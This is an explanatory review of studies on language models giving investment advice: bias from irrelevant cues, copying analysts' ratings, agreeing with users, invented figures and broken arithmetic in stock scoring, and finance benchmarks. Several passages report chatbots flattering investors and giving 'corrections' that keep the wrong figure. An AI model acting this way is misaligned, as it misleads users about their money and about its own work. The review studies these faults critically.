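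The models' choices and beliefs are less separate than the main result suggests, though. Each model chose an asset straight after describing the picture, but gave its probability only after seeing the stock's result for that round. When Zheng reversed the order and asked for the probability straight after the picture, the picture had a small but significant effect on the probability as well. A picture may affect whichever answer comes next, and beliefs may have been less affected in the main experiment because the models gave them later.

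The models bought the stock much more often than their own probabilities justified even when Zheng removed the pictures, so the pictures weren't the main reason that choices and beliefs disagreed. Changing the names to "Asset 1" and "Asset 2" didn't fix the mismatch, and neither did telling the models to base the choice only on the stated probability. The models could estimate p but often failed to apply the 80% threshold when choosing.

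The average also hides a large difference between model generations. For the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, each step towards cheerfulness added about 2.4 points, or 24 points across Zheng's ten-step scale. For the three GPT-5.4 models, each step added only about 0.3 points.

Zheng changed the training text as well as the prompt. One copy of GPT-4o-mini received extra training on about 5,000 invented items of good financial news, and another on a similar number of bad ones. The copy trained on good news then chose the stock 59% of the time, and the copy trained on bad news 34%. Restaurant reviews also had an effect. A copy trained on favourable reviews chose the stock 51% of the time, against 42% for a copy trained on unfavourable ones. Restaurant reviews contain no facts about investments, so this result supports the idea that the general tone of the training text can affect a model's recommendations.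 However, the extra training was much more concentrated than ordinary training, in which a developer mixes text of every tone.

### Companies the models already know

When a prompt names a company, a model draws on what it has learned about that company. In *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation*, Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested which investments seven models recommend when the prompt describes the investor but gives no information about any company. They wrote 16,200 prompts that varied the budget, the length of the investment, the investor's risk tolerance, the state of the market and the type of product, and put each prompt to each model five times. The models, all now old, included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.

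Apple and Microsoft were favourites across the models, and instructions meant to reduce the bias didn't remove it. Zhi and colleagues measured the concentration with the Gini index, which is 0 if a model gives the same amount to every product it names and approaches 1 if nearly all the money goes to a few. The average was 0.94 over all products and 0.95 for stocks. A model would score about 0.95 if it named 100 stocks and split almost all the money equally among five of them.

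The index is a poor measure of bias here because it covers only the products that a model named at least once. A model that always recommended the same ten stocks in equal amounts would score 0. Claude 3.5 Sonnet named 2,961 different stocks, and every obscure one it mentioned only once raised its score. An index fund that holds companies in proportion to their market value would also score high, since a few companies make up so much of the market. The repeated appearance of Apple and Microsoft fits the argument that models recommend what people often write about, but it also fits a sensible policy of avoiding small companies without any information about them.

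Lee and colleagues did supply evidence, but balanced it so that it cancelled out. They took 427 companies that had been in the S&P 500 for at least five years and had Gemini 2.5 Pro invent events for each, half good and half bad. Each event came with a claim that it would move the share price by 5%. Six other models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, then saw equal numbers of good and bad events and had to answer "buy" or "sell". Each model answered ten times per company, with the evidence in a different order each time. If a model kept giving the same answer, its training was presumably the reason.

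The score for each company was

$$\text{preference} = \frac{|\text{buys} - \text{sells}|}{10}$$

DeepSeek-V3 averaged 0.86 for the largest quarter of companies and 0.67 for the smallest, while GPT-4.1 averaged 0.43 and 0.40. Tossing a coin ten times would give about 0.25 on average, so GPT-4.1's answers were only moderately consistent. The formula ignores the sign, so ten buys and ten sells both score 1. Lee and colleagues' finding that most models prefer large companies therefore shows only that the models had more settled views about those companies, which could have been favourable or unfavourable.

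To test for a preference between investment styles, they wrote the case for buying from one point of view, such as momentum, and the case for selling from the opposite one, then swapped the two points of view. Four of the six models sided with the contrarian case significantly more often, even though the shares chatbots recommend in practice tend to be recent winners. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model, the difference could have been due to chance.

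Lee and colleagues then tested the models with unbalanced evidence. When a model saw only evidence against its usual answer, it switched its answer nearly every time. When the prompt also contained supporting evidence, for example two events in favour of that answer and three against, models switched far less often, especially Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3, whose usual answers were the most settled. In the test of styles, the strongest opposing case claimed a price move of 15%, compared with only 5% for the supporting case, yet most models switched less than 60% of the time.

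The same models readily accepted invented events when they saw nothing else. Distrust of such events doesn't explain that, even if it might be right for a company the model knows well. A little support for the usual answer seems to have been enough for the models to keep giving it. An investor who gives a chatbot mixed facts about a famous company may therefore get back the model's existing opinion, along with whichever facts agree with it.

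### One sentence from an analyst

The evidence a model is given often includes someone else's conclusion. For *Fin-Bias*, Hu and Zhao (2026) collected 8,868 analysts' reports on individual companies, each about 4,000 tokens long. The first sentence of each report gives the analyst's rating (bullish, neutral or bearish). They gave models the full report, the report without its first sentence, or the report with a false rating in that sentence. The prompt asked the model to analyse the report logically and give its own rating.

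GPT-5.1 agreed with the analyst 94.6% of the time when the report included the real rating and 87.4% of the time when it didn't. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 90.6% and 79.5%. High agreement without the rating isn't surprising, since the rest of the report argues for the analyst's view. Analysts are also rarely negative. Here, 72% of the reports were bullish and only 26 reports were bearish, so a model that always answered "bullish" would agree with the analyst 72% of the time.

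The false ratings are a better test. GPT-5.1 gave the false rating in 33.5% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 48.8%. The smaller open models ranged from 11% to 60%. Some of these matches would have happened anyway, because a model may disagree with the analyst for its own reasons. But when GPT-5.1 was shown no rating, it disagreed with the analyst's real one only 12.6% of the time, so at most 12.6% of its answers could have matched the false rating by coincidence. The false sentence therefore changed its answer in at least a fifth of cases, even though the pages of analysis that followed contradicted it. For GPT-4.1, the same calculation gives at least 38%.

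An analyst's rating is evidence, and a reader who knows less than the analyst may be wise to give it some weight, but the prompt called for an independent rating. If a user includes a broker's recommendation when asking a chatbot to check it, the chatbot may mostly restate it. Removing the rating from the report before uploading it is an easy precaution.

It's hard to tell from these data whether copying makes the ratings worse, because accuracy was low with or without it. Hu and Zhao ranked the stocks by their later performance and labelled the top 30% bullish, the middle 40% neutral and the bottom 30% bearish. The analysts' ratings matched these labels 33.1% of the time. GPT-5.1's ratings matched 33.0% of the time with the analyst's rating and 33.6% without it. When Hu and Zhao also removed every sentence containing strongly opinionated words, GPT-5.1 reached 34.2% and GPT-4.1 reached 35.9%.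 They present this as an improvement, but answering "neutral" every time would have been right 40% of the time, more often than the analysts or either model.

### Replies to investors' own ideas

The opinion in the prompt is often the user's own. Developers have long known that models tend to agree with users, partly because human raters like answers that support their own views. Investors with bad ideas need to hear objections, especially when they are looking for confirmation.

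In *Do AI Assistants Reinforce Investor Beliefs?* (2025), Balasubramaniam, Sabat and Ray compared replies from Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2023, with people's replies to the same 15,206 research posts, posted on r/wallstreetbets between 2013 and 2022. To measure the effect of a reply, they asked the same model how likely the share was to rise in the short run, first given only the post and then given the post and the reply.

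The average from the posts alone was 63%. People's replies lowered it by 23 percentage points and the model's replies raised it by 3, leaving a gap of 26 points. The model's replies to pessimistic posts were 13 points more optimistic than people's, when they should have been more pessimistic if the model were only agreeing with users. Balasubramaniam and colleagues conclude that the model had a general bias towards optimism. Telling it to answer as a professional investor reduced the gap by only about 14%.

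However, most of that gap comes from the forum members' replies, which lowered the score a lot, while the model's replies barely changed it. The members like to mock one another, and a language model acting as judge might read a joke or an insult as a prediction that the share will fall. With a second judge, the version of Mistral-7B without chatbot training, the gap was about 11 points. So the bias is probably real, but its size depends heavily on the judge. A more cautious reading is that the model failed to object to investors more than it encouraged them.

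The second judge scored replies from the version of Mistral-7B without chatbot training as only 2 points more optimistic than people's, compared with 11 points for the chatbot version. Both versions had the same original training text, so the later training must have added most of the chatbot version's extra optimism. That fits the earlier argument that training on human ratings can reward agreeable writing. But these numbers aren't reliable estimates for current chatbots, because Mistral-7B is tiny by today's standards and Balasubramaniam and colleagues limited its replies to 120 tokens, which leaves little room for analysis.

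### How forced choices differ from ordinary chats

Ordinary users seldom demand a one-word answer, and without that demand a chatbot might well reply that the evidence doesn't favour either of two companies with equally good news. Mai and colleagues excluded the few answers that made no clear choice, at most six for GPT-5. Zhi and colleagues told the models to give only names and amounts, so the models couldn't write out any working they might have needed to reach a good answer. None of these experiments let the model look up a company's accounts or today's share price, as a chatbot with web search can.

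These restrictions could exaggerate the problem, but ordinary chats are probably worse in other ways. Zheng points out that real requests for advice come mixed with stories, feelings and earlier messages, and that some chatbots also keep information about the user between conversations. In the experiments, the model was given one irrelevant picture at a time and told to ignore it. A user who complains about a lost job for half an hour before asking about a stock doesn't tell the model to ignore the complaints.

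Most of the experiments also balance the evidence on purpose, so that something irrelevant can tip the answer. This would be unrealistic for many money questions. For example, no picture should lead a model to recommend borrowing at 20% to save at 4%. But close decisions are normal when someone asks which share will beat the market, because share prices already reflect most public news. Small irrelevant influences can have the most effect on these decisions.

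The percentages describe many answers to the same prompt, while a user usually sees only one. If a cheerful picture raises the chance of a risky recommendation from 40% to 52%, most users who get that recommendation would have got it anyway. No single user could detect the effect, but it could shift a lot of money if millions of people used the same model.

### Newer models and models that reason

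GPT-5.4 is the newest model named in these papers, and developers have released better ones since. Newer models usually do better than older ones on the same test. Zheng's pictures had almost no effect on the GPT-5.4 family. Hu and Zhao's false ratings influenced GPT-5.1 less than GPT-4.1, though still in a substantial share of cases. In Mai and colleagues' experiment, however, the results show no steady trend across generations. GPT-4o chose the smaller company 21% of the time, GPT-5 9% and GPT-5.2 43%.

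Reasoning seems to help most when the task has a calculable answer. Zheng compared GPT-4o with o1, an early model that works through problems at length, on valuing lotteries and sure payments that took the same arithmetic to work out. GPT-4o misjudged both in similar ways, even when told to think step by step, which suggests that the arithmetic, rather than the risk, caused the errors. The values o1 gave were close to correct for both.

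Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their test suits reasoning models poorly, because such a model could add up the claimed price moves. Given three falls of 5% and two rises of 5%, it would answer "sell". They think this computation hides any bias. For an investor, though, a model should add up the evidence correctly. It is harder to know what the model would do with real evidence, which seldom states its effect on the price.

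Asking an ordinary model to think step by step helped less, reducing the average difference between models and people from 9 points to 6 in Mai and colleagues' stock question. A stricter instruction to calculate the proportion of good news moved the small DeepSeek-based model from 37% to 52%. But that instruction included a worked example in which 4 good reports and 1 bad count the same as 16 good and 4 bad, which nearly gives away the expected answer.

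*Testing how AI makes investment-related decisions* (Schmitt, 2026), written for Auburn University, describes the widest comparison. Stace Sirmans of Auburn and two colleagues asked 48 models 25 investment questions, each once in a neutral form and once in a form designed to bias the answer. For example, models were much more likely to recommend a bond described as having a 90% chance of keeping its good credit rating than the same bond described as having a 10% chance of losing it. A share's price from a year earlier also influenced their estimates of its value, although they had all the information they needed to value it today.

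Newer models were less prone to both mistakes, but they were more averse to losses and gave up possible gains to avoid them. Schmitt reports no figures for any of these effects, so it's unclear how large the improvement was. Strong aversion to losses may suit someone who will need the money next year, but it may be costly for someone saving for a pension thirty years away. A chatbot would therefore have to ask when the investor will need the money.

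## Audits of the working: wrong figures, formulas and sources

A recommendation can follow from its evidence and still be wrong if a figure is false or a calculation is bad. Finding such mistakes requires checking the working line by line, which Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk did in a study for Spain's securities regulator, published in March 2026. They also calculated how much money the recommendations would have made.

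### Ten months of Spanish shares

On the first trading day of each month from April 2025 to January 2026, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity to score each company in the IBEX 35 from 0 to 1. A high score meant the chatbot expected the share to beat the index over the coming month. The chatbots could search the web but use only information from before the end of the previous month. Each request began a new conversation with whatever version of the chatbot was available that day. Perplexity doesn't disclose which model writes each of its answers.

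They prompted the chatbot in three ways. The simple prompt let the chatbot choose its method. The structured prompt prescribed a scoring formula, with weights of 20% each for valuation and growth, and 15% each for financial health, price signals, the state of the industry, and sentiment. It also promised a $1,000 tip for a better answer and threatened a penalty for a badly built model. In the supervised version, a person checked the structured answers score by score and had the chatbot correct bad arithmetic, old data and misread ratios. The paper calls this "chain-of-thought reasoning", a term that usually means a model's own written working.

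### What they found in the working

The study sorts the mistakes into 22 types in four groups: finding data, interpreting it, calculating with it, and handling the task as a whole.

Many mistakes began with the data. Besides using the accounts of Amadeus Fire for Amadeus IT, a chatbot used a closing price of 18.40 that appeared nowhere in the available data. A chatbot also read the wrong row of a web table and reported a price-to-earnings ratio (P/E), which is the share price divided by a year's earnings per share, of 18.34. In another case, the chatbot combined a share price from 2024 with earnings from 2025. If a share rose from 20 to 30 euros between those years and the company earned 2 euros per share in 2025, this mismatch would give a P/E of 10 instead of 15, making the share look a third cheaper than it was.

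Sometimes the chatbots found the right data but misread it. They treated both a low P/E and low debt as bad signs. A low P/E can mean that investors expect profits to fall, but low debt is hardly a sign of poor financial health. The chatbots also combined debts in dollars with a market value in euros, and judged earnings growth from a single figure.

The most revealing mistake of interpretation was a P/E of 22 that a chatbot inferred from a text describing the company as "overvalued". In a table, that 22 looks like a ratio from the accounts. Under the structured prompt it would count towards valuation, so somebody's opinion would enter the final score as fundamental analysis and might be counted again under sentiment.

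Calculation errors could be large. One weighted score was given as 0.71 when the correct result was 0.56. Under the structured prompt, a company's valuation score would have to rise by three quarters of the scale to add 0.15 to its weighted score. Some category scores were impossible because they fell outside the range of the two measures they averaged, as 0.7 would for measures of 0.4 and 0.6. Chatbots also repeated an old final score beneath a new calculation. In another case, a chatbot replaced missing earnings with zero, which makes it look as though the company had no profits.

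One chatbot answer gave every bank the same score of 0.85. Another gave a company 0.72, but the chatbot couldn't reproduce the factors or weights behind the number, so nobody could check it. A chatbot also corrected the return on equity (profit as a percentage of shareholders' capital) it had given for a company, but kept using the wrong figure. A user who read the correction would reasonably assume that the score was now sound.

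Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk give an example of each type of error but no error rates, because they think rates depend too much on the prompt, the model and chance. That is a good reason not to quote one rate for all chatbots, but they could still have counted the errors in their own tests. Without those counts, readers can't tell whether the invented price was one case in twenty or one in two thousand. They report that the chatbots carried out many tasks correctly. Over the ten months, the chatbots improved at arithmetic and financial understanding and invented data less often, but they still made all four types of error in January 2026.

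### The fluency trap and four safeguards

Mistakes like these are easy to miss when the explanation reads well, which is the study's "fluency trap". A human analyst who writes carefully has probably also checked the sums, so it may be fair to trust the numbers because of the writing. But a language model can write equally well about a score of 0.71 and a score of 0.56. The study didn't test whether investors fall into the trap, but they plausibly could, since an ordinary reader has no reason to look up which Amadeus the accounts belong to.

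Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk propose four safeguards:

1. Make the model show its assumptions and intermediate calculations before it gives a result.
2. Require a source for every number, then open the source, since the model may have invented or misread it.
3. Have the model check its answer for impossible averages, missing steps and inconsistent results.
4. Keep a human expert involved throughout, especially to judge definitions, conflicting sources and one-off events.

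The third safeguard is weaker than it looks, because they also found that chatbots asked to fix a mistake often confidently gave a correction that still contained it. Recalculating the results in a separate program, as they suggest, is better. Showing the working helps a reader find errors, but it can't prove that the model used that working to reach the score, since models sometimes settle on an answer first. The fourth safeguard is probably the most effective, but an investor who can supply that expertise needs the chatbot much less.

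### Did better working earn more?

Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk measured returns by building a portfolio each month that bought the five shares with the highest scores and sold short the five with the lowest. Selling short means borrowing a share, selling it and buying it back later, which makes money if the price falls. With the simple prompt, the portfolios beat the index by an average of 0.35% a month, which could easily be chance, and ChatGPT's portfolios trailed it by 0.72%. The average rose to 2.24% with the structured prompt and 3.04% with supervision. The monthly information ratios for the simple prompt, the structured prompt and supervision were 0.06, 0.58 and 0.68.

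These are large numbers, but ten months is a short test. With only ten observations, the usual t-statistic threshold for significance rises from about 2 to about 2.26. ChatGPT's supervised result was 2.02 and DeepSeek's was 1.68, so neither reaches it, although the paper describes the supervised returns of all four chatbots as statistically significant. Gemini and Perplexity exceed the threshold with both the structured prompt and supervision.

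The comparison with the index is also awkward, because the result depends on the market's direction as well as the chatbot's picks. A portfolio that buys five shares and sells five short is little affected by a general rise or fall in the market, while the index moves fully with it. Suppose the five favourites rise 4%, the five rejected shares rise 1%, and the index rises 2%. The portfolio makes 3% and beats the index by 1 point. If the favourites instead fall 3%, the rejected shares fall 6%, and the index falls 5%, the portfolio again makes 3% but beats the index by 8 points. The chatbot picked equally well both times, since its favourites beat the index by 2 points in each case. A private investor who only bought the favourites would get that 2-point margin, before costs. The paper's description of the strategy mentions neither trading costs nor the fee for borrowing shares.

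It's also unclear how much of the gain came from the chatbots. The structured prompt supplied a formula that combines cheapness, growth, low debt and momentum, all of which investors used long before chatbots existed. The study doesn't include the natural comparison, a spreadsheet with the same weights and correct data. If the spreadsheet had earned just as much, the chatbots would have contributed only the data they collected, some of which was wrong.

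The supervised results also reflect the supervisor's own skill. Corrections sometimes continued after the first trading day, so the supervisor could have seen how prices had begun to move, despite being supposed to use only earlier information. Supervision also didn't make the chatbots better at predicting whether a share would beat the index. Across all 35 companies, they were right 57.9% of the time with the structured prompt and 57.1% with supervision. The extra return therefore came from the few shares at the top and bottom of the ranking, where luck matters most.

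Adding official filings gave mixed results. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk gave the chatbots the documents each company had filed in the previous month, asked for another score, and averaged it with the original one. They left out Gemini, whose free version couldn't read attachments when the study began. Their main comparison is between the other three chatbots with filings and all four without, so the table below also gives the average for those three without filings. The figures are monthly returns above the index.

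| Way of asking | All four, without filings | ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Perplexity, without filings | The same three, with filings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.35% | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| Structured | 2.24% | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| Supervised | 3.04% | 3.1% | 2.0% |

Filings improved returns with the simple prompt and reduced them with the other two. The paper attributes the reductions to DeepSeek, which often failed to read long documents in full, and reports that without DeepSeek, filings raised the average return across all three prompts from 1.7% to 2.5%. But even for ChatGPT and Perplexity alone, the supervised results fell from about 3.25% to 2.9%. So the claim that filings improve recommendations holds best for users who give the chatbot no other guidance. This makes sense because a filing replaces some of the unreliable web data but contains little about the coming month.

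### Where the 57% figure comes from

In September 2026 the press reported that 57% of chatbots' answers to financial questions were wrong. The figure comes from Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (2026), a report by a British company that sells AI to financial advisers. Professional Adviser's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026) reported it on 14 September. 金融界's *AI理财答错57%！最强模型也没过关* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial site, later cited the Financial Times for the same figure.

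Saturn asked 18 models 121 questions about debt, student loans, mortgages, pensions, inheritance tax and retirement. It asked each model every question five times, which produced 10,890 answers. The headline average leaves out one model that its developer had retired. *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reports that an answer passed only if it contained every figure, rule, warning and deadline on Saturn's list for that question. An answer with nine correct points and one omission therefore failed, as did one that was entirely false.

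This scoring rule greatly affects how the 57% failure rate should be interpreted. Randall reports that 18.4% of the failed answers left out a required figure, limit or deadline, and another 37.1% were incomplete in some other way. Invented rules accounted for 6.1% of failures and outdated rules for 2.3%. If each failed answer has one label, about 32% of all answers failed because they were incomplete and about 25% failed for other reasons, including about 3.5% that failed because of an invented rule.

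The models passed only 54% of the time on the easiest questions, which covered general financial knowledge and needed no calculation. Current models can surely answer more of these basic questions than that, so the length of the checklists probably explains much of the low score. On the hardest questions, which combined several tax rules with exact figures, the pass rate was 12%.

Incomplete advice can be harmful. Actuarial Post's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* describes answers that told people to pay off the debts with the highest interest first. That is good advice for someone who can pay all their bills, but someone who can't may lose their home by paying a credit card before the rent. Other answers were false. Claude Haiku 4.5 made a mistake about pension tax that could have cost a saver £17,500, and a Claude model cited a nonexistent rule that graduates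 can stop repaying a student loan when they move abroad.

Failure rates also varied by model, from 39% for Claude Opus 5 with reasoning to 82% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Randall gives averages of 63% for free models and 49% for paid ones. The 57% average therefore depends on which products were tested, and the failure rate a user faces depends on which one they use.

Saturn has an interest in the result. It serves more than 750 advice firms, and in July it was promoting an AI "operating system" for them, due to launch in September, according to Professional Adviser's *Saturn targets £800 advice journey with AI operating system* (2026). Its chief executive used the findings to call for regulation of AI advice. None of this shows the scores are wrong, but Saturn also chose the questions and decided what a complete answer had to include.

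In Saturn's test, 57% of answers about British personal finance failed a strict checklist. That doesn't mean 57% were false, but it is a good reason not to rely on a chatbot alone for a pension or tax decision. The result is very weak evidence about investment analysis, because questions about student loans and inheritance tax don't test whether a model can value a company.

### Company filings and an analyst's tasks

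Tests based on company documents are closer to that question, and scores on them have risen quickly. Fortune (2023) reported that Meta's Llama 2 answered only 19% of the questions correctly on FinanceBench, an early test of questions about company filings, when it had to retrieve the relevant passages from a database. Vals AI lists Claude Opus 5 at 73.19% on CorpFin, a later test that uses long loan agreements.

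Models now do even better on hard problems that mainly require calculation. AIMultiple's *Benchmark of 90+ LLMs in Finance* uses 238 such problems from the FinanceReasoning set. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max solved 88.24% of them, while an earlier Qwen3 model solved 62.61%.

Scores fall when a model has to find the figures, choose a method and carry the results through several steps. Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* (2026) sets 927 questions meant for an investment-bank analyst in their second or third year. The models have two hours per question and can search official US filings and the web, read pages, look up share prices and use a calculator. Experts wrote a list of checks for each answer and marked some as essential. An answer that fails an essential check scores zero, and otherwise it earns credit for the checks it passes. Three other language models grade the answers.

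In June 2026, Gemini 3.5 Flash led the new edition of the Finance Agent benchmark with 57.86%, followed by Claude Fable 5 with 56.31%. By 19 August the best score was 60.60%, and the leading model passed every check on 50.88% of the questions, according to AllMind AI's *AI Financial Research Benchmarks*. The top score on the previous edition, Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1* (2026), was 64.37% in May. Vals AI made the questions harder and the numerical tolerances tighter in the new edition, so the lower scores don't mean that models got worse.

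The average covers very different kinds of work. In June, the best scores were above 70% on questions about earnings and general questions about filings. They were between 45% and 50% on adjusting reported profits and comparing companies' valuations. No language model scored above 23% on building a financial model or working out the prices paid in past takeovers.

Long calculations give errors more chances to enter. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that all of n steps are right is

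$$0.95^{\,n}$$

If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it has a 60% chance of getting ten steps all right and a 36% chance for twenty. A valuation can need twenty figures, so a model that rarely gets any one figure wrong may still produce a wrong value most of the time. Some mistakes cancel out or hardly affect the value, but an error in the growth rate doesn't cancel out and changes the value noticeably.

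The tests can be wrong too. Vals AI publishes a model's answer that scored 60% on a question about the health insurer Centene. American insurers owe customers a rebate if they spend too little of the premiums on medical care, and the question asked whether Centene had to pay one in 2020 or 2025. The expected answer was no for both years. According to the model's answer, the company as a whole had spent enough, but the rules apply to individual plans in each state, and a Centene subsidiary had paid $87.5 million in rebates in Missouri in 2025. If that payment is real, the model's answer was better than the answer key. One doubtful question out of 927 doesn't overturn the test, but it suggests that a few of the "errors" are disputes about what the question meant.

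Building a complete spreadsheet is still difficult for recent models. On MBABench 2.0, a set of 101 expert-written tasks of this kind, Snorkel AI lists OpenAI's Astra with a pass rate of 15.8% and Claude Fable 5.1 with 7.9%. These rates aren't directly comparable with the 53.4 points out of 100 that Lu and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5 for its valuations, because their scale gives credit for partly correct work. A half-correct spreadsheet can still need hours of repair before anybody can use it.

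BankerToolBench tests language models on junior bankers' tasks. According to a gentic.news report on the test, Claude Opus 4.6's work looked polished, but its formulas were often incorrect or gave wrong numbers. GPT-5.4 met all the most important criteria on 2% of the tasks, and none of the models' work was ready to submit without changes. Both models are now several releases old.

Reliability depends on the type of task as well as its length. When micro1 tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, they scored 70% to 80% on treasury and operational tasks but were not yet reliable on questions about where to put capital, the kind investors mostly ask. Samaya AI, which makes its own financial test, argues that most existing tests only cover extracting data from documents, so a high score may show little about a model's judgement as an investor.

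Most of these companies sell training data, evaluations or financial software, so they benefit from the publicity when leading models fail their tests. But Finance Agent also shows models doing well on simple retrieval, and Lu and colleagues independently found that models were better at building a valuation than at choosing its inputs. The broad pattern is therefore probably right, even if the exact percentages depend on who set the test.

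### What search, code and citations fix

A chatbot that can search the web may still use old or false figures. All the chatbots in the Spanish study had web search, yet they repeatedly returned outdated numbers or reused old ones from previous queries, and problems with finding data persisted to the end of the study. The number of sources they searched also varied, from dozens for one request to only two for a similar one. More searching isn't always better. In Finance Agent, the weaker models relied more on searches that didn't lead to correct answers, while the stronger ones spent more of their effort on calculations after finding the right document.

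Code and calculators should prevent arithmetic errors, such as a weighted score of 0.71 where the inputs give 0.56, but not errors in setting up a calculation, such as a ratio that mixes dollars with euros. The models in Finance Agent had a calculator but still scored very low on financial modelling. Mercor (2026) found that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes applied the wrong financial operation to correct inputs. They also misread values in charts and crowded pages. Mercor used only 25 tasks, so its results are better evidence that these faults exist than of how common they are.

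Citations make errors much easier to find, though they don't prevent them. Anyone who opens a link to the accounts of Amadeus Fire can spot the mistake from the company's name. But citations can also be false. InvestmentNews' *AI platforms are giving ultra-wealthy families flawed financial answers, study finds* reports that earlier studies found hallucination rates of 20% to 37% for financial citations. That range comes second-hand from a report by the communications firm 5W, so it isn't a reliable estimate for current models. It also can't be compared with the 3.5% of Saturn's answers that failed because of an invented rule, since it measures errors in citations rather than answers.

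A model can give more accurate answers without giving better citations. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* describes tests by Hebbia, a company that builds AI tools for financial research. Claude Fable 5 was about 20% more accurate, in relative terms, on financial documents than the model it would replace, so a score of 60% would become 72%. Its citation match rate stayed roughly the same. The result comes from a customer and appears on the developer's own site, but neither would have much reason to invent a steady citation score.

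Two kinds of error remain even if every figure has a correct source and a program does all the arithmetic. One is a poor assumption, such as the growth rate in a valuation, which can't be looked up because it depends on the company's future. The other is omission, the most common fault in Saturn's test. Omissions are harder to check than figures, because a reader who doesn't know that overdue rent should be paid before a credit card bill won't notice that the answer left this out.

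## Historical tests and what the model already remembers

Researchers often test a model's judgement on historical data because the outcomes, such as a company's growth, are already on record. In a backtest, they give the model the information available on a past date, ask for a forecast, and compare the forecast with what happened next. They then repeat the process for later dates, often thousands of times. This works well for an ordinary formula, which uses only the data researchers give it. But a language model's forecast can also draw on its training text, which may describe the outcome.

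Norvik Lines, an invented shipping company, reports falling sales and heavy debts in its 2020 accounts. A researcher gives a model these accounts and asks whether earnings will rise or fall in 2021. The model's training text runs to the end of 2024 and includes many articles about how freight rates soared in 2021. It answers that earnings will rise sharply because demand for shipping is recovering and Norvik has spare ships. The forecast is right and the reasons are sensible, but nothing in the accounts supports them. This is look-ahead bias, an inflated result caused by information that wasn't available at the time.

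A little memory can inflate a score a lot. Suppose a model's analysis is good enough to get 52% of such questions right, and it also remembers the answer to a quarter of them. Its score in the backtest will be

$$0.25 \times 100\% + 0.75 \times 52\% = 64\%$$

Anyone who uses the model to forecast next year will get 52%.

Telling a model to ignore later information doesn't solve the problem. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, found that models could often recall exact economic and financial figures from before their training cutoff, even when the prompt told them to ignore information after an earlier date. Sarkar and Vafa (2024) discussed the limits of such instructions and recommended models trained only on text written before the period being tested.

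### Headlines from after the cutoff

A simpler solution is to test a model only on events after its training cutoff. In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) used a version of GPT-4 whose training text ended in September 2021. They gave it headlines about 4,123 US companies from October 2021 to May 2024, and it classified each one as good, bad or neutral for the company's share price.

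GPT-4 matched the direction of the market's first reaction on about 90% of days, but investors could not have profited from that reaction because the price had already moved. They could only try to trade on the slower drift over the next day or two. A portfolio that bought shares with good news and sold short those with bad news earned an average of 0.34% (34 basis points) a day before trading costs.

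Trading costs matter a great deal for a strategy that trades every day. A fund that holds a dollar of shares long and a dollar short, and replaces them all daily, trades four dollars of shares a day. A cost of 8.5 basis points per dollar traded would erase the gain. The drift was also strongest for small companies and after bad news, where trading and short selling tend to be expensive. Lopez-Lira and Tang conclude that only traders with very low costs, such as market makers, could have exploited the drift.

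Lopez-Lira and Tang also reported that the GPT-4 strategy's gains shrank. They measured this with the Sharpe ratio, the average return above the safe interest rate divided by the standard deviation of returns, usually stated per year. A ratio of 1 sustained over many years is very good. The strategy's ratio fell from 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024. They suggest that prices adjusted to news faster because more investors were using language models. That is plausible, but the evidence is a single downward trend that starts from one exceptional quarter.

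These tests give real evidence that GPT-4 understood business news. Over the whole period its Sharpe ratio was 2.97, against 1.66 for GPT-3.5, and most of the basic models lost money. GPT-4's lead was largest on news that takes some interpretation, such as share dealings by a company's own managers. But the tests required it to judge whether headlines were good news, not to value companies, which is a much larger task.

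### Accounts without names

Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2024), in *Financial Statement Analysis with Large Language Models*, tested something closer to fundamental analysis. They gave GPT-4 Turbo a company's balance sheet and income statement and asked whether its earnings would rise or fall the following year. To keep the model from relying on memory, they removed the company's name, replaced the years with labels such as t and t − 1, and put all the accounts into a standard format. The full sample had 150,678 sets of accounts from 15,401 companies between 1968 and 2021.

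| Forecaster | Correct direction |
|---|---|
| Assuming last year's change continues | 49% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, simple prompt | 52% |
| Analysts, within a month of the accounts | 53% |
| Analysts, four to six months after the accounts | 57% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, told to work through trends and ratios | 60% |
| Neural network trained on the same two statements | 60% |

The neural network's score comes from the full sample, where GPT-4 Turbo also scored 60%. The analysts' scores come from a smaller sample of companies that analysts covered.

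Two comparisons in the table suggest that the model was doing some analysis. Its accuracy rose from 52% to 60% when the prompt made it identify trends, calculate ratios and draw a conclusion. If it had been recalling the outcomes, the simple prompt should probably have worked about as well. The neural network was just as accurate, though it was trained only on data from earlier years and on no news text, so a model can reach 60% without any memory of what happened.

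Kim and colleagues also tested directly for memorisation. GPT-4 Turbo couldn't identify the company or the year from the anonymised figures. It was about as accurate on earnings for 2023, which came after its training period, as it was on earlier years, although the 2023 sample was smaller. It also wasn't unusually accurate during the financial crisis or the pandemic, when most companies did badly and memorised results would have improved its predictions.

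The guessing test is the weakest of these checks, since a model might associate a set of figures with later trouble without identifying the company. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026), a test of this bias, cites earlier evidence that models can recognise companies from context after researchers mask the names. That evidence came from written disclosures, which contain many more clues than a standardised balance sheet, so anonymised numbers are probably safer than anonymised text. Still, Kim and colleagues' 2023 test is better evidence than the model's failure to guess names.

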